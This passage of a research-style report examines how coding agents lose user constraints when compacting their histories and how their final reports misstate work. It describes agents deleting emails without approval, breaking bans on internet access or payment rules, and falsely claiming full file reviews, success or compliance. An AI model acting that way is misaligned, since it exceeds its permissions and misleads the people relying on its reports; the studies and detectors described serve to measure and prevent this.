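*q* ÷ (1 − *r* + *q*)

With *r* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, this is 0.75, whereas without any recovery the probability would fall towards zero.

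Errors don't have to compound, even without recovery. *MaxIM* (2026) includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, a summary with room for everything the task requires can be updated without losing anything relevant. The proof doesn't show that a language model will find a way to do this. A more practical solution, from *ConCise* (2026), is to add new conclusions to a list and never rewrite the old ones. This stops the old conclusions from degrading, but the list keeps growing.

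### Why the predictions might fail

Logs have more structure than most documents, which could make them easier to summarize. Zhuang and colleagues' system can keep a field exactly, replace it with a pointer to the stored original, summarize it or drop it. For the refund log, it might keep the test counts exactly and replace the full test output with a pointer. Such a summary could avoid many of the predicted errors. But the system selects what to keep mainly by what the agent's remaining steps require, so it might drop the restored migration edit, which matters to the user but not to the rest of the task.

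Structure also helps models find errors. In *CodeTracer*, GPT-5 had to identify the steps that led to a failure. Its F1 score was 18.8 out of 100 with the raw logs and 48.0 with a system that organized the steps into a tree, separating those that only inspected something from those that changed something. Even with the tree, the model made many mistakes. Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) write in *LLM4Log* that ordinary software logs are only partly structured, and that their most informative messages are often rare and hard to find among routine ones.

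The exact values in logs are another possible advantage, since a summarizer can copy "42 passed, 1 skipped" instead of interpreting a vague remark. But models make copying errors. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, cite evidence that models miscopy long random identifiers, and saw fewer invented references when they used short ones. Having an ordinary program copy the values is safer.

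The strongest reason for doubt is that an agent can often reread what a summary left out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that in several common tests the goal is fixed and the agent's progress stays on disk, so the agent can recover almost everything from its files. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues deleted parts of coding agents' histories while the agents worked. When they kept the two most recent turns, the number of tasks solved did not fall significantly in 37 of 42 comparisons. Agents often made up for the loss by rereading, and deleting tool results raised the share of repeated reads to as much as 7.5 times its normal level.

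Rereading the files would recover some facts from the refund log but not others. The test file still contains the mark that skips the failing test. The restored migration probably shows no trace of the edit, and the agent might learn about the staging time-out only by running the check again. If the user stated the ban on migrations only in the conversation, no file contains it. In the model above, *q* could therefore be high for the skipped test and close to zero for the ban.

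The deletion experiments may also overstate how much agents would recover after a summary. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues marked each deletion with a short note, so the agent could detect that content was missing. A summary usually has no such notes, so the agent may have no cue to reread anything.

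## What agents lose when they summarize their own history

An agent that works for hours may replace its history with a summary a dozen times or more. This process, called compaction, is therefore a direct test of two of the predictions, that summaries drop limits on how to work and that repeated summarizing compounds the losses.

### How compaction works

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor compact their histories in roughly the same way.

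1. The software that runs the agent counts the tokens in the history and starts a compaction at a threshold. The default is 150,000 tokens in Anthropic's *Compaction* and 90% of the context window in UK AISI's *Compaction*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing agents.
2. The software sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, with a prompt that asks for a summary. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help to continue the task, including its state and the next steps. It doesn't mention the user's constraints.
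3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software removes the old history from the model's context and puts the summary in its place. Developers can choose to keep the latest turns word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.
5. The agent continues from the summary. When the context fills up again, the model summarizes a text that begins with its previous summary.

The complete log usually stays in storage, so the software could write every summary from the original. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory* that this would be slow and expensive. They estimate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. Most summaries are far shorter, which would save most of the time, but reading the history would still cost $8.

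Suppose the software compacts the refund agent's history after step 6, and the model writes this:

> Summary D: The goal is to fix refunds. The agent edited the refund module, and 42 tests passed. The next steps are to run the staging check and, if it fails, change the migration.

Summary D omits the skipped test and the ban on editing migrations, and its last step has no basis in the log. When the staging check times out, an agent that continues from D may well edit the migration again.

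*KVMem* (2026) gives a short argument for why some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Let *C*(*H*) be the summary of a history *H*. Because a summary holds less information than its source, there must be different histories *H*₁ and *H*₂ with

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂).

If the refund log and a copy without the ban on changing the migration both produce Summary D, an agent that has only the summary cannot tell whether it may change the migration. A summarizer could avoid harmful confusions like this if it knew what the agent would need later, but it has to choose what to keep before anyone knows.

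Longer summaries would help, but models don't lengthen them much as the history grows. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize histories of different lengths. As the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 tokens to 98,000, the average summary grew only threefold, from 981 tokens to 3,015. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one hardly changed the length. The AI scribes likewise wrote equally long notes for short and long consultations. Cim and colleagues also had each model summarize the same history ten times, and the summaries generally varied more as the history got longer. Whether a summary mentions the skipped test may therefore depend partly on luck.

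Summarizing damages exact records most. Tirmazi and colleagues put a list of 15,000 items into a history and told Anthropic's compaction service that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure built for such questions, made far fewer errors in the same space. This is an extreme case, but it supports having an ordinary program keep exact values.

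### An agent is a different kind of reader

A summary for an agent has to include things that a summary for a person can leave out. The refund agent's user remembers forbidding migration edits, but the agent knows about the ban only from its context. The user does need to be told about the skipped test, even if it doesn't affect the agent's next step.

A person who doubts a summary can also open the log, but agents seem to make little use of that option. In one experiment in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, the software saved the full history to a file before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. No model did measurably better as a result, and one did worse on one of the tests.

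The rates at which agents lose instructions are therefore weak evidence of how often summaries for people omit what those people need. Both kinds of summary are still difficult to write because the summarizer must choose facts before knowing the reader's questions. Some of the agent's losses may also affect people, because an agent that has compacted its history writes its work report from what remains. If its summary omits a skipped test, the user may never learn that the test was skipped.

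### Rules that disappear from one summary to the next

The same study used ProgramBench to measure how long rules survive repeated compaction. In this test, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch with only a runnable copy and its documentation. The user's first message sets three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Compaction removes that message, so the rules stay in the agent's context only if each summary repeats them. The compaction prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

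Claude Sonnet 5 judged which rules each summary still contained. The last column of the table gives the compounding model's prediction, which assumes that every summary loses rules at the same rate as the first.

| Summary | Rules missing (of 3) | Share of rules kept | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| 10th | 1.93 | 36% | 3% |
| 15th | 2.41 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 30th | 2.65 | 12% | under 0.01% |

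The true losses may be slightly larger. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries by hand, and in most of the disagreements, the judge had marked a rule as kept that the researcher marked as missing.

Losses accumulate, as the compounding model predicts, but far more slowly than a constant loss rate implies. The most likely reason is that some items are more easily lost than others, so losses slow down once those items are gone.

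Suppose, for example, that 60% of the rules have a 0.95 probability of surviving each summary and the other 40% have a 0.3 probability. Then 69% survive the first summary and 36% survive ten, as observed. Many other mixtures would fit equally well.

Whether a rule survives seems to depend mostly on which model writes the summary. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The three rules were omitted at similar rates, each missing from between 77% and 82% of a subset of 1,660 summaries.

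Rules may also be easier to preserve in later summaries than in the first. For the first summary, the agent has to pick the rules out of a long history, while for the second it starts from a short text that may already list them. Dropped rules might also reappear. An agent whose download fails could write "no internet access" in its next summary without remembering that the user had forbidden internet access. The study tested neither possibility.

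The mix of runs also changes from row to row. At the lowest threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 28 times per run on average, GPT-5.4 15 times and Claude Opus 4.6 5 times. The later rows therefore consist mostly of runs by the models that lose the most rules. This shift lowers the observed figures, so it can't explain why more rules survived than predicted. A fixed set of runs would probably have kept more than 36% of the rules at the tenth summary. Part of the fall from 36% to 12% may be due to the Claude runs having ended.

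### Whether agents break the rules they lose

An agent whose summary drops a rule doesn't necessarily break it. The researchers examined runs that had followed the rules up to the first compaction. Agents later broke a rule in 0.6% of the cases where the latest summary had dropped it (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of the cases where the summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). This small difference could easily be due to chance. All 26 violations concerned internet access.

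The timing of violations doesn't show whether dropped rules caused them either. According to the main text, cheating began before the first compaction, but the appendix shows this for 10 of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 rule-breaking runs and only 1 of the 21 by the two GPT models. In most of the other 20 GPT runs, the model broke a rule that its latest summary had dropped. But the GPT models dropped most rules at nearly every compaction, so this would often happen by coincidence.

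Ordinary test scores wouldn't show the loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their histories often or rarely. The agent can reread its code to see how far it has got, and a score that counts working features doesn't measure whether the agent has forgotten a rule.

Training could make this worse. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed only the model that wrote an agent's summaries, and the agent solved 49.0% of software tasks with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best. They then trained models to write summaries, rewarding only task success. This improved results on coding tests, but such training doesn't reward preserving a rule that the test doesn't enforce.

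### Instructions in real sessions

Real users' instructions are more varied than a benchmark's. The study that included the ProgramBench experiment also examined 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents. A model listed 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied, and 81% of them survived in the next summary.

How often summaries lost a constraint depended heavily on its kind. They lost 6.2% of *feature requirements*, which describe what to build, 35.9% of *process instructions*, such as a request to pause for review between phases, and 36.8% of *scope exclusions*, such as "don't touch this file". With a judge from another company, the overall loss was higher (24.5% instead of 19%), but the contrast between feature requirements and the other two kinds was the same.

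This supports the prediction that summaries omit limits on how to work more often than they omit the goal. The ban on editing migrations is a scope exclusion, one of the categories most likely to be omitted. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the ban.

As in ProgramBench, the effect on behaviour was unclear. When a lost constraint became relevant again, the agent violated it in 7 of 24 cases, compared with 26 of 137 for constraints that had survived. The difference was not statistically significant, and half of the lost constraints never became relevant again.

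### A test with planted constraints

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They define a *side constraint* as an instruction about how to carry out a task that stays in force for later turns. They wrote 15 of these, such as "don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and inserted each into 50 long histories of three kinds. GPT-5.4 then judged whether summaries of these histories still stated the constraint. On average, they did so 17% of the time.

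Results vary widely around the average. The table shows the percentage of constraints each method kept from histories of about 100,000 tokens (220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini).

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
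| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The Pi prompt, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses, has a section for constraints and preferences. That section helped a lot in the tool-use and research histories but not in the chats. The chats were a severe test because Wang and colleagues built each one by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a constraint from the first could easily look out of date by the last.

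In the tool-use histories, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the history grew, while the summary stayed nearly the same length. This decline is expected, given the limit on coverage.

Wang and colleagues moved the same constraint to different places in the history, which is a fair test of the prediction that summaries lose the most from the middle. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, tool-use summaries kept 36% of the constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. In histories half as long, the figures were 59%, 70% and 81%. The prediction was therefore wrong, at least for constraints. The summaries lost the most from the beginning, where users tend to state their rules. The researchers conclude that a constraint survives better when it is close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end.

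Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive summarization. Introducing it with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1% to 22.0% for gpt-oss-120b with Anthropic's prompt in the tool-use histories. Repeating the constraint in several messages also helped, and most of the gain came in the first ten repetitions.

### An agent that deletes emails

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a lost constraint can do harm. They modelled the experiment on a reported case in which an agent deleted a user's emails. The user asked a gpt-oss-120b agent to go through 460 emails and suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The software compacted the history when it reached 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but did not approve any deletions.

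No agent deleted an email before the compaction, but agents did so in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. They deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) that continued from a summary without the constraint, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) whose summary kept it. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent trials.

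The link between a lost constraint and harmful behaviour is much stronger here than in ProgramBench. One likely reason is that the constraint concerned the agent's next action. In Wang and colleagues' example, the summary had also turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting emails. When the user repeated the constraint after the compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so keeping a constraint in the context doesn't guarantee that an agent follows it.

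### Why one study found 17% and the other 81%

The choice of summarizers explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues' 17% is a plain average over the 24 figures in the table, including those for two methods that don't write summaries. Without those two, the average is 23%, and for GPT-5.4-mini alone it is 50%. The real sessions came from Claude Code, which probably used stronger models. In ProgramBench, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules on average, close to the 81% in the real sessions.

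The studies also counted different kinds of constraints and judged survival by different standards. More than a third of the 269 real constraints were feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues would mostly treat as part of the task. Of the process instructions and scope exclusions alone, about 64% survived in the real sessions. A constraint in those sessions counted as surviving if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues' judge required the summary to state it as an instruction.

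Finally, each planted constraint appeared once, in the first message of a history mostly unrelated to it. Real users state constraints throughout a session, often about the current task, and the agent may repeat them.

However, real wording alone doesn't close the gap. Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints from GitHub issues, along with the logs of agents that had worked on them. None of the six methods kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. These were the weaker methods, which didn't use GPT-5.4-mini, and this again suggests that the summarizing model matters a great deal. For a recent model in an ordinary coding session, the 81% is probably the better estimate, with a lower figure for prohibitions.

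### Keeping constraints in a separate list

Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the model to preserve every lasting constraint. Retention in the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3 30B, but most constraints were still left out.

Using a separate small model to record constraints worked much better than relying on the summarizer. The model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting constraint to a list, which the software attaches to the end of every summary. The list kept 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history. Later summaries don't rewrite the list, so its contents can't gradually disappear. Similarly, in *ConCise*, new conclusions never replace old ones.

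The list also improved behaviour. Wang and colleagues gave a model questions with two possible answers, one of which violated the constraint. In the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted answer 46% of the time when the history never contained the constraint, 65% with the full history in its context, and 96% with a summary and the list. Agents may therefore follow constraints better with a summary and a list than with the whole history, at least when the model is fairly weak and the history is long.

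The test constraints were easy to recognize because they were worded like standing instructions. A remark like "The live database worries me a bit" might not make it onto the list, although a colleague would understand it as a request for caution. The small model skips duplicates, but it never shortens the list, because its instructions don't cover removing a constraint that the user later withdraws.

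For the refund log, the list would contain "do not edit the database migrations" but not the skipped test, because the small model takes constraints only from the user's messages and the skipped test comes from the agent's own actions.

### Plans that the summary adds

Summary D also contains a step that nobody asked for. Compaction prompts can lead to such additions. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 29 prompts from agent software and found that 21 include instructions to provide decisions or next steps. A model that follows such a prompt has to infer what the agent should do next, and the agent later reads that inference alongside facts from the log.

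One experiment measured how much of a summary has no source. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, and wrote the summaries using OpenClaw's prompt. A separate model then judged whether each summary entry contained information from a tool result or the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
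| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

The percentages count entries without a source, which are not necessarily errors. The user's instruction didn't count as a source, because the software in this experiment always kept it in the agent's context. OpenClaw's prompt also requires the summary to repeat the user's request as the first pending item, so many entries in the last row must be restatements of the task. Other to-dos are plans, which tool results rarely contain. Min and Chen describe all the percentages as upper bounds. In a labelled sample of decisions and to-dos, their judge recognized only 64.2% of the entries that did have a source, so the true shares are probably much lower.

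Every summary contained about four unsupported decisions and to-dos. Only 20.5% of them reappeared in the next summary. The models wrote most of them new each time, so a single clean-up would not be enough.

Decisions and to-dos with a source disappeared almost as quickly. Of these, 22.6% were still present one summary later, 14.4% after two and 6.6% after four. If the loss rate were constant, as the compounding model assumes, only 5% would remain after two and 0.3% after four, so the losses again slowed down. Many of these losses are harmless, since finished to-dos should disappear and the count treats reworded entries as gone.

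### Failures that follow a summary entry

Min and Chen also traced 35 failed runs back to the action that made the task fail. In 29 of them, the agent was acting on a specific entry in its summary. Tool results supported only 4 of these entries, contradicted 3 and contained nothing about the other 22.

In 15 runs, the summary changed the meaning of the task. One user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary reduced this to sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. In 5 other runs, the summary added a deliverable that the task didn't call for, such as a final answer.

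The 29 failed runs are limited evidence against summaries, because an agent with a compacted history presumably follows its summary when it succeeds too, and Min and Chen give no matching count for successful runs. In their labelled sample, 90.6% of entries without a source were correct, compared with 92.2% of entries with one, so a missing source hardly predicts an error. The failures were also concentrated in a few tasks, and nine came from variants of the same task.

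Removing the entries provides better evidence. Min and Chen's remedy, *source-judged compaction*, deletes every entry the judge considers unsupported and leaves the rest of the summary unchanged. They tested it with two models on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts.

| Test and model | Full history | Summaries | Summaries with the source check |
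|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The check helped in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 points. The smallest gain was only two tasks out of 95, but on AppWorld the check recovered between a third and two-thirds of the performance lost to compaction. It cost less than $0.002 extra per task. Deleting true entries along with false ones evidently did little harm, probably because the agent could return to the user's instruction and plan again.

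That protection may be missing in other settings. The experiments compacted histories of only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens and always kept the instruction. If the software had also removed the instruction, as in ProgramBench, the check could delete "do not edit migrations", which Wang and colleagues' list would preserve, because it would find no source for it. Min and Chen acknowledge that in longer conversations the user's earlier messages would have to count as a source.

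### Whether omissions or additions do more harm

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined agents that fixed software or searched the web and found that omissions accounted for roughly 90% of the failures caused by compaction. In one case, an agent was looking for a first name shared by two people whose mothers also shared a first name. It had partly verified "Tom", the right answer, and had two other names still to check. The summary listed only those two, and the agent never returned to Tom.

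The disagreement with Min and Chen is partly about classification. The agent in this example lost Tom, which is an omission, but its next action followed a summary entry to check the others. Min and Chen's method would record the entry. Their agents also always kept the user's instruction, so their summaries had less to preserve. Omissions probably cause more failures in ordinary use, where the summary may also have to preserve the instruction.

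Chen and colleagues propose a remedy for both kinds of error. The agent keeps working from its full history while another model call writes the summary in the background. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken two to four more steps. A judge then checks whether the summary contains the facts and intentions behind those steps, and the software repairs the summary if it doesn't. Compared with ordinary compaction, this raised the share of tasks solved by up to 8.8 percentage points.

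The method works because most errors appeared quickly. In web searches, all the first visible errors came within two steps of the compaction, and in coding tasks 88% came within three. But the method can check only what the agent uses in those steps. If the refund agent is working on the staging check then, nothing would prompt the judge to check for the ban on migrations. The agent may need that ban an hour later, and a separate list of constraints would still contain it.

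## What agents' final reports misstate and leave out

When an agent stops, the user usually reads its work report and not the log. Some errors in these reports begin as compaction losses. Others occur while the relevant tool results are still in the agent's context. Suppose the refund agent ends with this:

> Report E: Refunds are fixed. I edited the refund module, and 42 tests pass.

Report E is Summary B plus the agent's note from step 8. It has the same three omissions and adds a claim that no test or check in the log establishes.

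### Unfaithful claims in real sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* measured how often real reports contain such claims. The researchers randomly sampled sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and took one work report from each, for a total of 435. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the log up to that point, and another checked the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what the log established. A claim did not count as unfaithful just because it had not been tested.

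Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained more than one. The study's detection results imply that 484 of the 2,356 labelled claims, or about 21%, were unfaithful. If those claims were spread at random, roughly three-quarters of the reports would contain one, so the errors must be concentrated in certain reports. A user who finds one unfaithful claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the report.

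Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a lower rate in *AgentSWE*, but they looked only for false claims of completion. They had coding agents build or improve other agents and compared 61 final reports with the records of the work. In nine reports (15%), the records contradicted a claim of completion. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

SWE-chat examines what unfaithful claims get wrong, using a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Several cases involve a *pull request*, a proposed code change that someone must approve and merge into the main code.

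| Category | Share of claims | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported that the total had risen from 6 to 14. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had been closed to new changes for over an hour when the agent wrote the fix. |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the user's pull request had not changed. |
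| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent stated as fact that one audio component was causing silence, although nothing in the log singled out that component. |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories.)

"Refunds are fixed" would be an overstated success, of the subtype in which an agent treats an intermediate result as proof that something works. In a similar real case, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

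The 69.3% share probably doesn't apply to unfaithful claims in general, because this set includes only claims that a user noticed and challenged. Users soon notice when a feature doesn't work, but they may never learn that an agent gave the wrong cause for a bug or credited a result to the wrong version of the code.

In many of these cases the agent had actually made the edits and passed the tests, but drew the wrong conclusions from them. Similarly, when capable models summarize documents, they misreport the source more often than they invent things. After the challenge, correcting the error typically took three more messages from the user and between five and six minutes of recorded agent activity, though some cases took far more.

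### Checking the claims automatically

In the same study, the researchers built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It identifies the checkable claims in a report and checks each against the log, guided by the four categories. The researchers compared it with a plain prompt that asked the same model, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" Both had the full report and the log that preceded it.

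| | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Flagged claims that were unfaithful | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Unfaithful claims missed (of 484) | 63 | 195 |
| Faithful claims flagged (of 1,872) | 42 | 78 |

(The counts in the last two rows follow from the published percentages.)

One report described a list with "infinite scroll", although the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught this error, but the plain prompt didn't. Checking the claims one at a time probably helped, but the detector also had the categories and a fixed output format, and the study can't separate their effects. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

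Some of the false alarms concern how much a report may infer. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before, and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never confirmed that the file was there.

Neither the 37.24% nor the detection rates include omissions. Without "Refunds are fixed", Report E would have the same perfect claim-support score as Summary B and the same three omissions. The researchers warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. In one of their cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. Deleting that sentence would remove the error, but also the record of the six places where the agent did add the tooltip.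 An accurate correction would keep those six and note the exception.

### Files that agents never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) counted false claims and omissions separately. They gave agents between 100 and 519 files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of 240 mathematical proofs. The agents had to write a short brief and explain how they had scoped their review. Because the user had asked for that explanation, there was no room for the usual argument about whether the reader needed an omitted fact.

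The researchers worked out from the tool results which files an agent had seen:

1. A program collects the lines of every file, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and keeps those that appear in only one file.
2. It searches the tool results for these unique lines, including the results that any subagents received. (A subagent is a second agent to which the first one hands part of the work.)
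3. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears there.

The study generously counts a file as reviewed if the agent saw at least one line of its contents, though not if it saw only the file's name. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. It had seen part of each one but only 57% of the lines, and the study counts that review as complete.

Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The files fitted into the context window of every commercial model, so a lack of space doesn't explain this. An LLM judge then compared the agents' reports with the coverage results. Agents claimed full coverage in 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%. The table shows eight of the twelve models. The last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

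| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed full coverage | Left the gap unmentioned | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
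| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

(Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures come from 40 runs instead of 100.)

Grok-4.6 ranks far ahead of Claude Opus 5 if only false claims are counted, at 9.8% against 59.0%. It ranks behind Opus when omissions are also counted, with misleading reports in 75.6% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59.0% for Opus.

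Some reports greatly overstated what the agent had read. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports made true statements but left out what the agent hadn't read, which is harder to notice. GPT-5.6 Terra, asked whether a payments service was ready for release, correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But it had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 disclosed in one report that it had not read 113 of the proofs and called them "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

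False claims and omissions are sometimes hard to tell apart. Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each report eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the incomplete reviews. Most of the remaining disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or only implied it. The combined figure of 80.4% is therefore more reliable than the separate figures for false claims and omissions, although a judge can also be consistently wrong.

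These rates come from only five tasks, which the researchers designed to be demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore do not represent ordinary work. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly with Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects in the files, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents missed these defects at very different rates, depending on how they read the files and reported their findings.

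| Review | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, with the gap unmentioned | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, with a claim of full coverage | 58.2% |
| Incomplete, with the gap disclosed | 76.8% |

In the abstract's comparison of the third row with the first, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed about 1.8 times as many defects. But the agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more, so the false claims can't be the cause. These agents missed more partly because many of the disclosures came from the review of proofs, where the defects were especially hard to find. Whether the agent had seen the evidence mattered most. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all of the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Disclosing a gap still gives the user a reason to look in the unread files, even though the agent has missed the defect.

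In a separate experiment with six models, agents read more thoroughly when told to use subagents. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 of 600 when subagents were forbidden to 195 of 600 when they were required. Because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 30%, even though the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

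### Actions reported without the rule they broke

An agent can also report an action accurately without mentioning that a rule forbade it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) put agents into simulated organizations and gave them tasks they could not finish without breaking a rule. In one task, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. Sometimes the user stated the rule, and sometimes it appeared only in an internal document. A program detected violations from the tool records and the final state of the data. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then sorted the final reports from 178 violations that twelve open models committed.

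| Content of the final report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement that the agent had complied | 60 | 34% |
| The action, but not that it was a violation | 49 | 28% |
| The violation, with a justification | 43 | 24% |
| The violation, without a justification | 24 | 13% |
| No mention of the violation | 2 | 1% |

The 49 reports in the second row are difficult for either kind of automated check to catch because they describe the action but omit its connection to the rule. A claim checker would pass the description because the log supports it, and a checker that looks for "the agent released the payment" would find it.

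Summary C of the refund log has the same gap. It includes the fact that the agent "also edited a migration and restored it", but not that the user had put migrations off limits. The user will realize that the edit broke a rule, but a colleague who never saw the instruction won't, and neither will a user whose organization keeps the rule in a document they haven't read.

A few extra words can turn an incomplete description into a false one. In the payment task, Gemma 4 12B released the money through an option meant for payments that a bank had returned. It wrote in its report, "I proceeded with the on-account disbursement method as per the documentation." The model did use that method, but "as per the documentation" is false because the documentation did not allow the method in this case.

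Complete omissions were rare here, at 2 of 178, but in 27.5% of the incomplete file reviews the agent did not mention the gap. One likely reason is that the forbidden action also completed the task, so any account of the result would tend to include it, while an unread file produces no result to report.

The percentages apply only to this sample, because Lee and colleagues chose violations that occurred when the software urged the agent to keep going but not in a matching run without that pressure. They also capped the number per model. The models differed greatly, with Gemma 4 26B falsely reporting compliance in 12 of 20 cases and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10. When the judge classified 21 runs a second time, it put 18 of the reports in the same category as before.

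### Requiring a report to state its limits

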